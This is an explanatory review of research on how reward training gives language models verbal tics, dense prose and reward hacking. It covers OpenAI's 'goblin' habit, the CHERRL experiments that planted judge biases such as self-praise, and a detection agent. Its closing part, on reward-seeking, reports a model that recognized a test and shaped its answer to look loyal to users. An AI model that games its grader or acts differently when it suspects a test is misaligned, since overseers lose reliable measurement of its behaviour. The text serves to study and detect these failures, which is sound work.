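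Instructions to be playful might be enough to make the model use the word "goblin", so OpenAI checked for an effect of training. It compared outputs written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

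Comparing outputs for the same task ensures that outputs mentioning goblins didn't score higher just because they came from higher-scoring tasks. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward, because those outputs may have been more playful throughout. This distinction matters little for training, since an update like GRPO's also reinforces words that merely accompany the rewarded style. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in reward, so it is hard to tell how strong the incentive was.

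OpenAI also does not describe the form of the reward in detail. It may have been a rubric, a reward model, or an LLM judge with a short description of the personality. The case is good evidence that a reward for style can spread a verbal habit, but it may not have involved a rubric.

### How the habit spread

A third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to responses with it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

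A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose training raises the log-odds of a word by the same amount $b$ in every context. If the word's probability was $p$, it becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{b}}{1-p+p\,e^{b}}\approx p\,e^{b}\quad\text{when } p \text{ is small.}$$

With $e^b=4$, a probability of 1% under the Nerdy instructions rises to 3.9%, and one of 0.01% elsewhere rises to 0.04%. Both roughly quadruple, but users would notice the first much sooner. OpenAI concludes from the parallel rise that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, but doesn't report a test of the mechanism.

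Verbal habits can also spread through reused training examples. Playful answers earn higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often as it trains. If developers then use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, the next model learns the word by imitation, even if nobody rewards it again. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

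OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. The published figures don't separate the effect of the reused examples from that of any remaining reward.

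OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the wording in files the company had posted publicly. The instruction also covers gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Such an instruction hides the habit in one product but doesn't change the model's underlying tendency.

### "Not X but Y" in models and people

A sentence like "This isn't a phone, it's a lifeline" rejects one description in order to offer a grander one. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) connects the pattern with epanorthosis, the classical figure in which speakers correct themselves for effect. A program counted three forms of it: "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y", and the two-sentence version. The model texts came from three sizes of Anthropic's Claude, with prompts that never mentioned the figure. The table gives occurrences per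 10,000 words:

| Genre | Human text | Claude models | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

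In speeches, the models used the figure about twice as often as people did, and in informal answers about a fifth as often. The other differences could easily be due to chance. Even these two results are fragile, because a strict correction for seven tests would require a p-value below about 0.007. Most of the human speeches, essays and fiction are at least a century old, so changing taste may explain part of any difference.

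The counting program is another source of error. Boggia checked an Italian version by hand and found that 82% of its detections in model text were genuine, compared with 17% in human text, where the same words usually expressed an ordinary contrast. The 82% figure rests on only 26 passages, according to *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026). If the English version made errors at the same rates, the true figures for informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for the models, and the models' apparent shortage would almost vanish. Their excess in speeches would grow from about twofold to elevenfold. English may well be easier to search than Italian, but the errors probably run in the same direction.

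Larger studies find a clearer excess in other kinds of text. Peng and colleagues found that five commercial models used the equivalent Mandarin phrase 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as it appeared in a collection of human writing. They also asked whether each use was needed. "The bottleneck is not the processor but the disk" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the processor to no effect, but the contrast is unnecessary if nobody had suggested that the processor was the problem. Of 307 model uses, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, compared with a third of 33 human uses. Only 1.3% of the model uses were wrong.

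*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the related phrase "rather than" in papers on language processing. The phrase appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. To see what models do by themselves, the researchers had them write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers published in 2019. The phrase appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the original papers, 0.08 times in those by GPT-4o, an older model, 1.62 times in those by GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.98 times in those by GPT-6 Sol.

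### Remedies for contrast sentences

Boggia tested remedies in Italian, where human speeches and essays contain about 12 to 14 contrast sentences per 10,000 words. A one-line instruction telling Claude models to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern cut the rate from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in essays. The two larger models stopped using it. In promotional text the rate fell by about half, but this could be due to chance.

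Two other methods also need no training. Generating six answers and picking the one with the fewest contrast sentences cut the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9, and having the model rewrite its draft cut the rate to zero. Zero may be too low, since people also use contrast sentences, often for good reason.

For a more lasting change, Boggia trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Boggia first tried DPO on 570 pairs of plain and emphatic answers, but the rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9, even though the model had learned to rank the training pairs correctly. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7.

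The adapter's strength is adjustable. At three-quarters strength, essays contained 12.3 uses per 10,000 words, close to the human rate. At one-quarter strength, promotional text rose to 96.0 uses, from 68.5 without the adapter. These figures come from six prompts with six answers each, and Boggia didn't measure whether the changes altered the content.

A model can also use one form of contrast less and another more. When GPT-6 Sol revised the papers it had written from 2026 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that one form seldom replaced the other within the same sentence, so the change was spread across the whole text. Even so, a filter for one phrase could make the habit look rarer than it is.

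### Does preference training explain the contrasts?

Boggia suspects two causes: the large amount of promotional writing on the web, and people's preference for answers that sound confident. The paper measures neither, and it doesn't compare a base model with a version trained on preferences.

Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for an incentive to use "rather than". In two collections of human judgments, answers containing the phrase had 1.24 and 1.37 times the odds of being preferred, after adjusting for length. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with the phrase would have a 55% to 58% chance of being preferred. In two collections judged by GPT-4 models, the odds ratios were 0.99 and 1.09.

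Answers that contain "rather than" may be better in other ways, so the researchers also edited single sentences. They replaced each "rather than" clause with one of about the same length that drew no contrast, and scored both versions with four open reward models. The models gave the original a higher score in 67% to 71% of cases. The content of the original clauses may explain the higher scores, since each sentence had only one replacement, but length can't.

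Evaluators also seem unable to tell when a contrast is useful. Both LLM judges that Peng and colleagues tested favored the Mandarin phrase about as much where the context gave no reason for it as where it was useful. Training with such a judge would do little to teach a policy the difference.

These results show an incentive for the habit, but the training that outsiders can inspect hasn't produced it. The collection with the odds ratio of 1.09 was used for preference training of Tülu 3. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 write papers from 2019 abstracts. The phrase appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.09 times after preference training and 0.04 times in the final model. Only three to six of the 45 papers at each stage contained it, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

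The Mandarin phrase became more common in Tülu 3 after preference training, but it was still rare. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints that Peng and colleagues studied used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing and 2.4 to 8.7 in the commercial models. The commercial models' high rates therefore seem to come from something specific to their training, such as private preference data or a reward that open models lack.

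Rewarding honesty or careful claims may be one cause of contrast sentences. In a large public dataset, researchers had assigned each answer a system prompt at random. Prompts about honesty raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, compared with prompts about helpfulness. The random assignment makes this good evidence of the prompts' effect, but the models date from 2023, and a training reward may not have the same effect as a prompt.

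Zamaraeva and colleagues also noticed sentences that reject a stronger claim, such as calling something a hypothesis "rather than a tested mechanism". In one sample, none of the 50 uses of "rather than" from 2019 papers did this. In papers by GPT-6 Sol, the share rose from 6% in first drafts to 26% after the model revised its work in response to a critical review. Nobody has tested whether a criterion against overstated findings rewards this habit, but it might, since denying a claim that nobody made is an easy way to look careful.

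### Prose that is too dense

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) measured features that earlier research on reading had linked to difficulty. Some of them are easy to illustrate:

| Feature | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | The fix the team wanted | The fix that the team wanted |
| Noun used as a verb | Calendar the call | Put the call on the calendar |
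| Object with a verb meant for living things | The cache forgets the value | The value is no longer in the cache |
| Stacked nouns | A user session timeout warning | A warning that the user's session will time out |

They also measured the distance between grammatically linked words, such as a subject and its verb, and how predictable the wording was. For one measure of predictability, they counted pairs of neighboring words that never occurred in a large reference collection of text.

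The study covered 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, in casual chats, coding sessions and school essays. Clark and colleagues compared their writing with film subtitles, posts from a question-and-answer site for programmers and others, and 2,934 good essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine leading models used more rare word pairs than people did, and more verbs that didn't suit their inanimate subjects. In chat, most of the nine also stacked more nouns, put related words farther apart, and used more relative clauses without "that".

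The human baselines are imperfect. The two results that hold for all nine models have only the student essays as a direct comparison, and teenagers may write simpler essays than adults. Film dialogue is also a poor comparison for advice about renting an apartment.

A second comparison avoids this problem. Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. If a feature becomes rarer, the model could have said the same thing in a more ordinary way. Most of the features did become rarer, especially in chat and coding. Translation software tends to produce common wording and might simplify human prose as well, but it changed the text of the small Llama models and the Olmo base model much less. In the Olmo family, translation changed word predictability more for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model, and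 most for the reasoning model.

The differences between leading models show that greater capability doesn't inevitably make prose difficult. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the gap was clear in eight of them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what changed. The study shows that the models use features known to slow readers down, but it didn't test the texts on readers, so it didn't measure how much harder they are to read.

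### A length penalty that changes grammar

Clark and colleagues suggest that dense prose comes from training models to give correct answers in mathematics and coding. Such training rewards the result, whether or not a person can follow the explanation. If there is also pressure to save tokens, the model may learn to compress its language.

They tested part of this idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence, and a program checked whether the sentence was correct. Each event had two correct wordings, usually one token apart in length, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". GRPO training subtracted a penalty of $\lambda$ for every token, and some runs also penalized drift from the starting model, with a strength of $\beta$. In theory, if the long wording has $\Delta$ extra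 tokens, the best policy under both penalties multiplies the starting model's odds of choosing the short one by

$$e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to use either wording and $\beta$ is 0.04. A penalty of 0.01 for one extra token raises the share of the short wording to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 raises it to 92%. Without the drift penalty, nothing in the reward stops the share from approaching 100%.

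In the runs without the drift penalty, every length penalty made the model almost always prefer the short wording. The model also began to drop "that" in constructions it hadn't been trained on. Only one of four less similar constructions changed, with the model now choosing "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house".

In the runs without either penalty, which rewarded only correctness, the share of short wordings ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. The wording drifted under that reward, but the length penalty determined which way it drifted. The experiment therefore supports the claim about saving tokens more than the claim about correctness. It doesn't show that a length penalty causes stacked nouns or odd verbs, or that commercial developers used such a penalty on the models in the study.

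The long answers that rubric training produces can also have too much in each sentence. Human preferences and rubrics often reward extra content, while Clark and colleagues attribute compression to training with checkable results. A rubric combined with a length penalty could encourage both length and density, because the policy would get the highest reward by covering many criteria in few words. A researcher could test this by training the same model on one rubric with several length penalties, then measuring how long its answers are and how easily people read them.

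### Human text, training and tired readers

All of these patterns came from human writing, but that doesn't explain why they became so common. GPT-4o also learned from human text, and it used "rather than" no more often than the 2019 researchers did. Newer models may have learned from text that older models wrote, which would resemble the goblin loop on a larger scale.

People also pick up words from models. According to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, words that the chatbot overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. Some of the increase in the 2026 papers may therefore come from people who wrote every word themselves. Recent human text is also a poor baseline because it can make a model's habits look normal.

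Some of the complaints may come from readers growing tired of a phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues had two team members mark which uses of "rather than" they found annoying, without knowing which papers the uses came from. One marked 11.5% of the uses from 2026 and 1.6% of those from 2019. The other marked 8.3% and none. Of the 116 uses from 2026 that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both.

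Even so, most readers will meet a use that annoys them if the phrase appears often enough. If each use has a probability $p$ of annoying a reader, the probability that at least one of $k$ uses in a paper does so is $1-(1-p)^k$. The median 2026 paper has six uses, so it has a 52% chance of annoying the first reader at least once. This calculation assumes no fatigue, which would make $p$ rise as a reader sees more uses. The first reader felt fatigue, but the share of uses labeled annoying stayed flat during the labeling. The share was higher in a later set, at 17.9% of 2026 uses, so it is still unclear whether fatigue has an effect.

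Reputation may also matter. Two other readers tended to judge passages containing "rather than" to be AI writing, though they did no better than chance at telling passages by GPT models from passages in 2019 papers. Fatigue and reputation could explain why people now object to a phrase they once ignored, but not a sevenfold increase that software counted.

Contrast sentences most likely come from some part of commercial post-training, plausibly because of preferences for emphatic or careful-sounding answers. Pressure to save tokens could plausibly explain dense prose, but the only direct evidence comes from a small model and covers a few points of grammar. Outsiders could study both habits only through finished models and substitute graders.

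To investigate the goblins, OpenAI had the outputs from training, the rewards they had received, the word counts with and without the rewarded personality, and the data passed on to the next model. It also helped that "goblin" is easy to count and seldom belongs in an answer about software, whereas a contrast or a missing "that" is often good English. The inquiry did not include a second training run without the Nerdy reward, or the reverse test of deliberately planting a word preference in a judge. Any developer that keeps its training records could repeat the comparison for contrast sentences by checking whether answers that contain them earned higher rewards than other answers to the same task.

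## An experiment that planted biases in the judge

OpenAI found the source of the goblins by searching its training records. A more direct test is to give a judge a preference on purpose and see whether the policy picks it up. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at three Chinese universities, does this with a test environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). CHERRL rewards one chosen habit by a known amount, so an experimenter can watch what happens to the habit and to the rest of the answer as the habit spreads.

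### A bonus of known size

Two judges, both copies of the open model Qwen3.5-27B, read every answer. One scores it against the rubric from 0 to 1, as in ordinary training. The other checks only whether the answer contains the chosen habit. The reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the answer contains the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. In the main runs $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the habit earns as much as half the rubric.

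Suppose four answers to a prompt have clean scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and only the weakest contains the habit. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.725. GRPO reinforces the weakest answer and makes the other three less likely, including the best one. If all four contain the habit, the bonus raises every reward equally, so the clean scores determine which answers GRPO reinforces.

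The researchers planted four preferences, one at a time:

- **Particular words.** On one dataset these were words related to "empower", and on the other they were closings such as "feel free to ask".
- **Blessing phrases**, meaning warm or reassuring sign-offs.
- **Self-praise**, such as a closing remark that the answer meets the user's needs.
- **A fixed format**, in which the answer has a three-part structure, for example exactly three headed sections.

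The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of requests with explicit constraints. They tested four planted preferences on each dataset, for eight settings in total, and also trained a policy on each dataset without any bonus. Within a dataset, only the planted preference changes, so CHERRL comes close to the retraining experiment that could link a habit to a grader. The main weakness is that each setting had only one run at the main bonus size.

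### When a habit counts as established

To compare habits, the researchers defined the *onset* of hacking as the point when each habit took hold. They identified it by combining two measurements at every training step. The first is the average gap between the reward and the clean score. Because the bonus is 0.5, this gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so it reaches 0.10 when 20% of answers earn it. The second is how many of the answers with a reward of at least 0.99 match a list of patterns for the habit.

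The researchers smoothed both measurements over five steps and tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share of high-scoring answers (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 combinations, they found the first step at which both measurements reached their thresholds. They took the most common of these steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

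The share among high-scoring answers overstates how common the habit is, because an answer with the habit needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while one without it needs 0.99. The gap doesn't have this problem. With either measurement, the onset can come while the clean score is still rising, so it marks when a habit spreads, not when quality starts to fall.

### What the policy learned

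Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. In these runs, the reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or leveled off. In the other two, the policy never adopted the planted bias, which was blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that both were too rare for the policy to find in time.

The table gives the policies' scores on tests of the skill they were trained for. The test for VerInstruct is IFBench, which measures instruction following.

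| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | no hacking | 43.2 |

On instruction following, all three habits left the policy worse than before training. In medicine, the policies that learned particular words or blessing phrases still scored slightly higher than the untrained model, but lost most of the gain from training on the rubric alone. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both tests, by 9.6 points on IFBench and 11.3 on HealthBench compared with training without a bonus. Early in training, self-praise had tended to appear in weaker answers. GRPO reinforces a whole answer at once, so rewarding self-praise may also have reinforced their other flaws.

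An LLM judge that compared whole answers didn't always score the damaged policies lower. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored this way, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, and the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suggest that self-praise may have raised that judge's scores too.

These runs are good evidence that a judge's preference can cause a stylistic habit, including the self-praise that Meta's researchers saw with a judge that had no planted bias. They show less about how strong the preference has to be. A bonus of 0.5 is worth as much as five criteria in a rubric of ten equally weighted ones, and the policy gets it every time. Real judges are less consistent and have several biases at once. In two settings, the habits also spread with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but the experiment included no bonus smaller than 0.3.

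Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, a bonus of 0.05 would have as much effect as one of 0.5 on prompts where the clean scores are equal. A small bonus has little effect when the clean scores differ by much more than the bonus.

The clean score also comes from a language model. To check it, two of the researchers rescored answers from 24 training steps with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, which is small compared with a bonus of 0.5. But the judge and the researchers would both miss any fault that the rubric leaves out, so a steady clean score doesn't prove that the answers stayed as good.

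### Habits that already accompany good answers

Some habits took hold seven times sooner than others. The researchers' main finding is that a habit spreads earlier if it already tends to appear in good answers. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any habit had taken hold, counting an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B\mid T)\big)}{P(B\mid \neg T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B\mid \neg T)\big)}$$

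$B$ means that the answer contains the habit, $T$ that it is successful, and $\neg T$ that it is unsuccessful. Suppose 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain the habit. The odds are $0.2/0.8=0.25$ among the successful answers and $0.3/0.7\approx0.43$ among the unsuccessful ones, so the odds ratio is about 0.58. When the ratio is below 1, the habit is more common in unsuccessful answers, and the finding predicts a late onset.

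| Dataset | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Onset | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

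The rank correlation between the ratio and the onset is −0.83. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this negative would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the six runs cover only four kinds of habit, and two of those, the "feel free" closings and the blessing phrases, are very similar. The pattern also depends heavily on the two self-praise runs, because the other four ratios are fairly close to 1 while their onsets range from 68 to 301.

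The ratio is unstable. For two of the settings, the researchers measured it at all three bonus sizes, over both the first 30 and the first 60 steps. Particular words on HealthBench always took hold well before the fixed format on VerInstruct, so they should have had the higher ratio. They did in only one of the six comparisons, the one that appears in the main results. The researchers nevertheless describe the relationship as holding at every bonus size.

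An experiment in which the researchers controlled the association themselves gives better evidence for the general idea. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer someone had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the model's choice was correct. In a later test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, and ignored them if they had been right 10% or 25% of the time.

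Following a suggestion that is often right helps a model earn reward, but adding "feel free to ask" doesn't improve a medical answer. Soubki and colleagues therefore also ran a simulation in which the trait had no effect on the reward. The trait still became more common when it accompanied good answers and less common when it accompanied poor ones. It couldn't spread if no answer contained it.

They explain this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average level changes from one generation to the next. For a habit in a model's answers, the change in its frequency equals the covariance between having the habit and the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. If we assume that this factor rises in a straight line with the reward, the change in the frequency $p$ of a CHERRL habit is proportional to

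$$p(1-p)(\alpha+d)$$

where $d$ is the average clean score of answers with the habit minus that of answers without it. This leaves out GRPO's comparison within each prompt, but it gives a rough idea of how much the association with quality matters.

If half of all answers succeed, and the clean score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then answers that show the habit with an odds ratio of 0.58 succeed 40% of the time and the rest 53%. This makes $d$ about −0.13 and lowers the last factor in the formula from 0.50 to 0.37, so the habit takes about a third longer to spread than one unrelated to quality. In CHERRL, self-praise took four to five times as long to spread as particular words did on the same dataset. By this estimate, the association with poorer answers explains only a small part of the delay.

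### Rare habits take longer

A habit's starting frequency could explain more. By the same formula, a habit that starts in 0.1% of answers takes almost seven times as long to reach 20% as one that starts in 10%. CHERRL didn't match its habits for starting frequency, so self-praise may have been rare at the start. The researchers give rarity as the reason no habit took hold in two of their settings.

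Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a similar experiment that varied the starting frequency. The company, which sells computing for model training, had a Llama model with one billion parameters write stories about an ancient forest. In each run it secretly rewarded one word:

| Word | Stories containing it at the start | Steps until half contained it |
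|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

Adjusted for starting frequency, "forgotten" and "midnight" spread at almost exactly the same rate. At that rate, "Tuesday" would have needed about 29 steps. It probably took longer because it was rarely sampled. With 128 answers per step, a word found in 0.16% of answers appears in fewer than one step in five.

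The policy also seems to learn a hidden preference sooner when it has no legitimate way to raise its score. In other runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" in answers that also had to satisfy a list of writing constraints. When an answer had to pass every check, which the model almost never managed, the word reached half the answers after 38 steps. When the only check was so easy that the model always passed, it took 47 steps. It took 77 steps when the model was rewarded for the share of seven checks it passed and could improve gradually.

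*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that starting frequency isn't decisive either. In its 325 training runs on coding tasks, the model could get full reward by cheating on the tests, and a model that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to cheat most of the time. Onset also varied between runs with the same settings, and the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by an average of 24%. CHERRL has only one run per setting, so its onsets of 68, 91 and 116 are too close to rank with confidence. The difference between 91 and 460 is much too large to attribute to this variation, but it could have several causes.

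### Why the fixed format spread slowly

Five of the six habits increased by at least 40% within 100 steps of their onset. The exception was the fixed format on VerInstruct, which grew so gradually that its onset could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

The researchers suspected that the format was hard for such a small model to produce. To test this, they directly asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to show each habit and had the judge for that habit check the results. In 300 trials, the model produced the particular words 100% of the time, blessing phrases 98.7%, self-praise 95% and the fixed format only 66%. The bonus gives no partial credit, so an answer with two of the three required sections earns nothing extra.

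This explanation is plausible, but only one habit was both hard to produce and slow to spread. A larger bonus didn't speed up the format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The researchers take this as evidence that difficulty determines how fast a habit spreads. But GRPO could produce the same result because it divides by the spread of the rewards, which largely cancels the size of the bonus when clean scores are close. A better test would be to teach the model the format first and then see whether it spreads faster.

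### Finding the onset in training logs

In ordinary training, nobody has a clean score to compare with the reward. The researchers therefore built an agent that looks for hacking using only the training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the clean scores or the planted preference. It can read samples, run calculations and keep a list of hypotheses. It typically compares answers from across the run, picks out a suspicious habit, counts it at several steps, and then narrows down when the count begins to rise.

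The table compares the agent with other detectors. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, which the researchers also ran with the detection agent's model, Qwen3.5-plus. The simple monitor used that model too, but it read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps and couldn't choose where to look. Costs are averages over four runs.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed | Cost per run |
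|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent | 120 | 0 of 6 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 of 6 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 of 6 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 of 6 | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor | 217 over three runs | 3 of 6 | $0.003 |

The detection agent was off by at most 16 steps in five of the six runs. Most of its total error came from the fixed-format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301, still within the range of plausible onsets. The simple monitor missed the same three HealthBench runs whether or not it saw the scores.

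The agent was better at finding when a habit began than at naming it. It described the blessing phrases as padding with commentary about the answer. It labeled the "feel free" closings as growth in length, although it cited the phrase as evidence, so an engineer would need to read the examples before changing the reward.

Finding when hacking began requires looking at enough intermediate steps. In a trial with another model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints of the run that rewarded "empower". It recognized the hacking but dated it to step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116. A person checking a log by hand could make the same mistake by reading only the latest answers.

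The agent did all these searches after training had finished, so it could use late answers, where the habit was obvious, to work out what to look for in earlier ones. Monitoring a run in progress would be harder. The comparison also included only runs in which hacking had occurred. Running the agent on the two settings where no habit took hold, and on the policies trained without a bonus, would show how often it raises a false alarm.

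## Whether the habits show a model aiming at its grader

The CHERRL runs show that a judge's preference can cause a habit, but they don't show what the policy learned. A policy that ends its answers with praise may have learned only to write the praise, or it may have learned that something scores its answers and that praise raises the score. A model engages in *grader-directed optimization* if it works out what its grader rewards and pursues it even when the user or developer wants something else. Such a model could change its behavior as soon as it had reason to think the scoring had changed, whereas a habit learned without that aim would persist until further training removed it.

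### Three explanations for one habit

Suppose a medical policy ends most of its answers with "This response is complete and accurate."

The sentence may be a fixed habit that GRPO made more probable because it appeared in some high-scoring answers. This could happen without the model having any notion of a grader. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait spread even though it didn't affect the reward, and the policy was only a table of probabilities, which can't represent a grader. OpenAI's goblins also look like a fixed habit, since they spread to responses that the reward for playfulness didn't cover.

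Self-praise may instead follow a rule triggered by a cue. If it earned credit mainly on prompts with long lists of requirements, the model could learn to add it only when a prompt contains such a list. This rule depends on context but contains no information about why the list matters.

The policy may instead be aiming at its grader. In that case, it has some internal representation of what scores its answers and what that grader rewards, and it writes the sentence to earn a high score.

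During training, all three policies write the same sentence. Their predictions differ when the grader's apparent preferences change and the policy gets no new rewards:

| What the policy learned | It learns that the grader now penalizes self-praise | The prompts lose their lists of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit | Keeps the sentence | Keeps the sentence |
| A cue-dependent rule | Keeps the sentence | Drops the sentence |
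| To serve its grader | Drops the sentence | Drops it only if the change suggests different scoring |

A policy could adopt a preference that no reward had taught it, such as starting every answer with a date, whether it serves its grader or its user. It could do so by inferring that the grader or user likes dates.

### Why following the grader is ambiguous

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They use *reward-seeking* to mean the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information that the model has absorbed and that can affect what it does.

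The measurements mostly covered small choices in Python code that have no right answer. A programmer can build a list with a one-line list comprehension or a loop of several lines. Strings can have single or double quotes. Code can catch an error and carry on, or stop at once.

If a model learns that its grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to satisfy the grader. It may also have concluded that users want comprehensions, or the new information may just have made it more likely to write them. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law prefers comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and it wrote comprehensions.

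Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is simpler but unreliable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks for a random odd number and a stray block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model answered 4. But models also recognize such prompts as tests. In another transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that, so its answer misleadingly looked loyal to users.

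### Teaching two copies opposite facts

The researchers therefore taught the model this information through further training. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where the desired fact was true. One document, a screencast script, claimed that solutions with comprehensions passed 96% of code quality checks in training. The model under study then learned to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. The documents described what each party prefers but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behavior to copy.

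To deal with the ambiguity, the documents set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Each trained on roughly 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the other party. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has feature $f$, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

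where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers the feature and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other party prefers its opposite.

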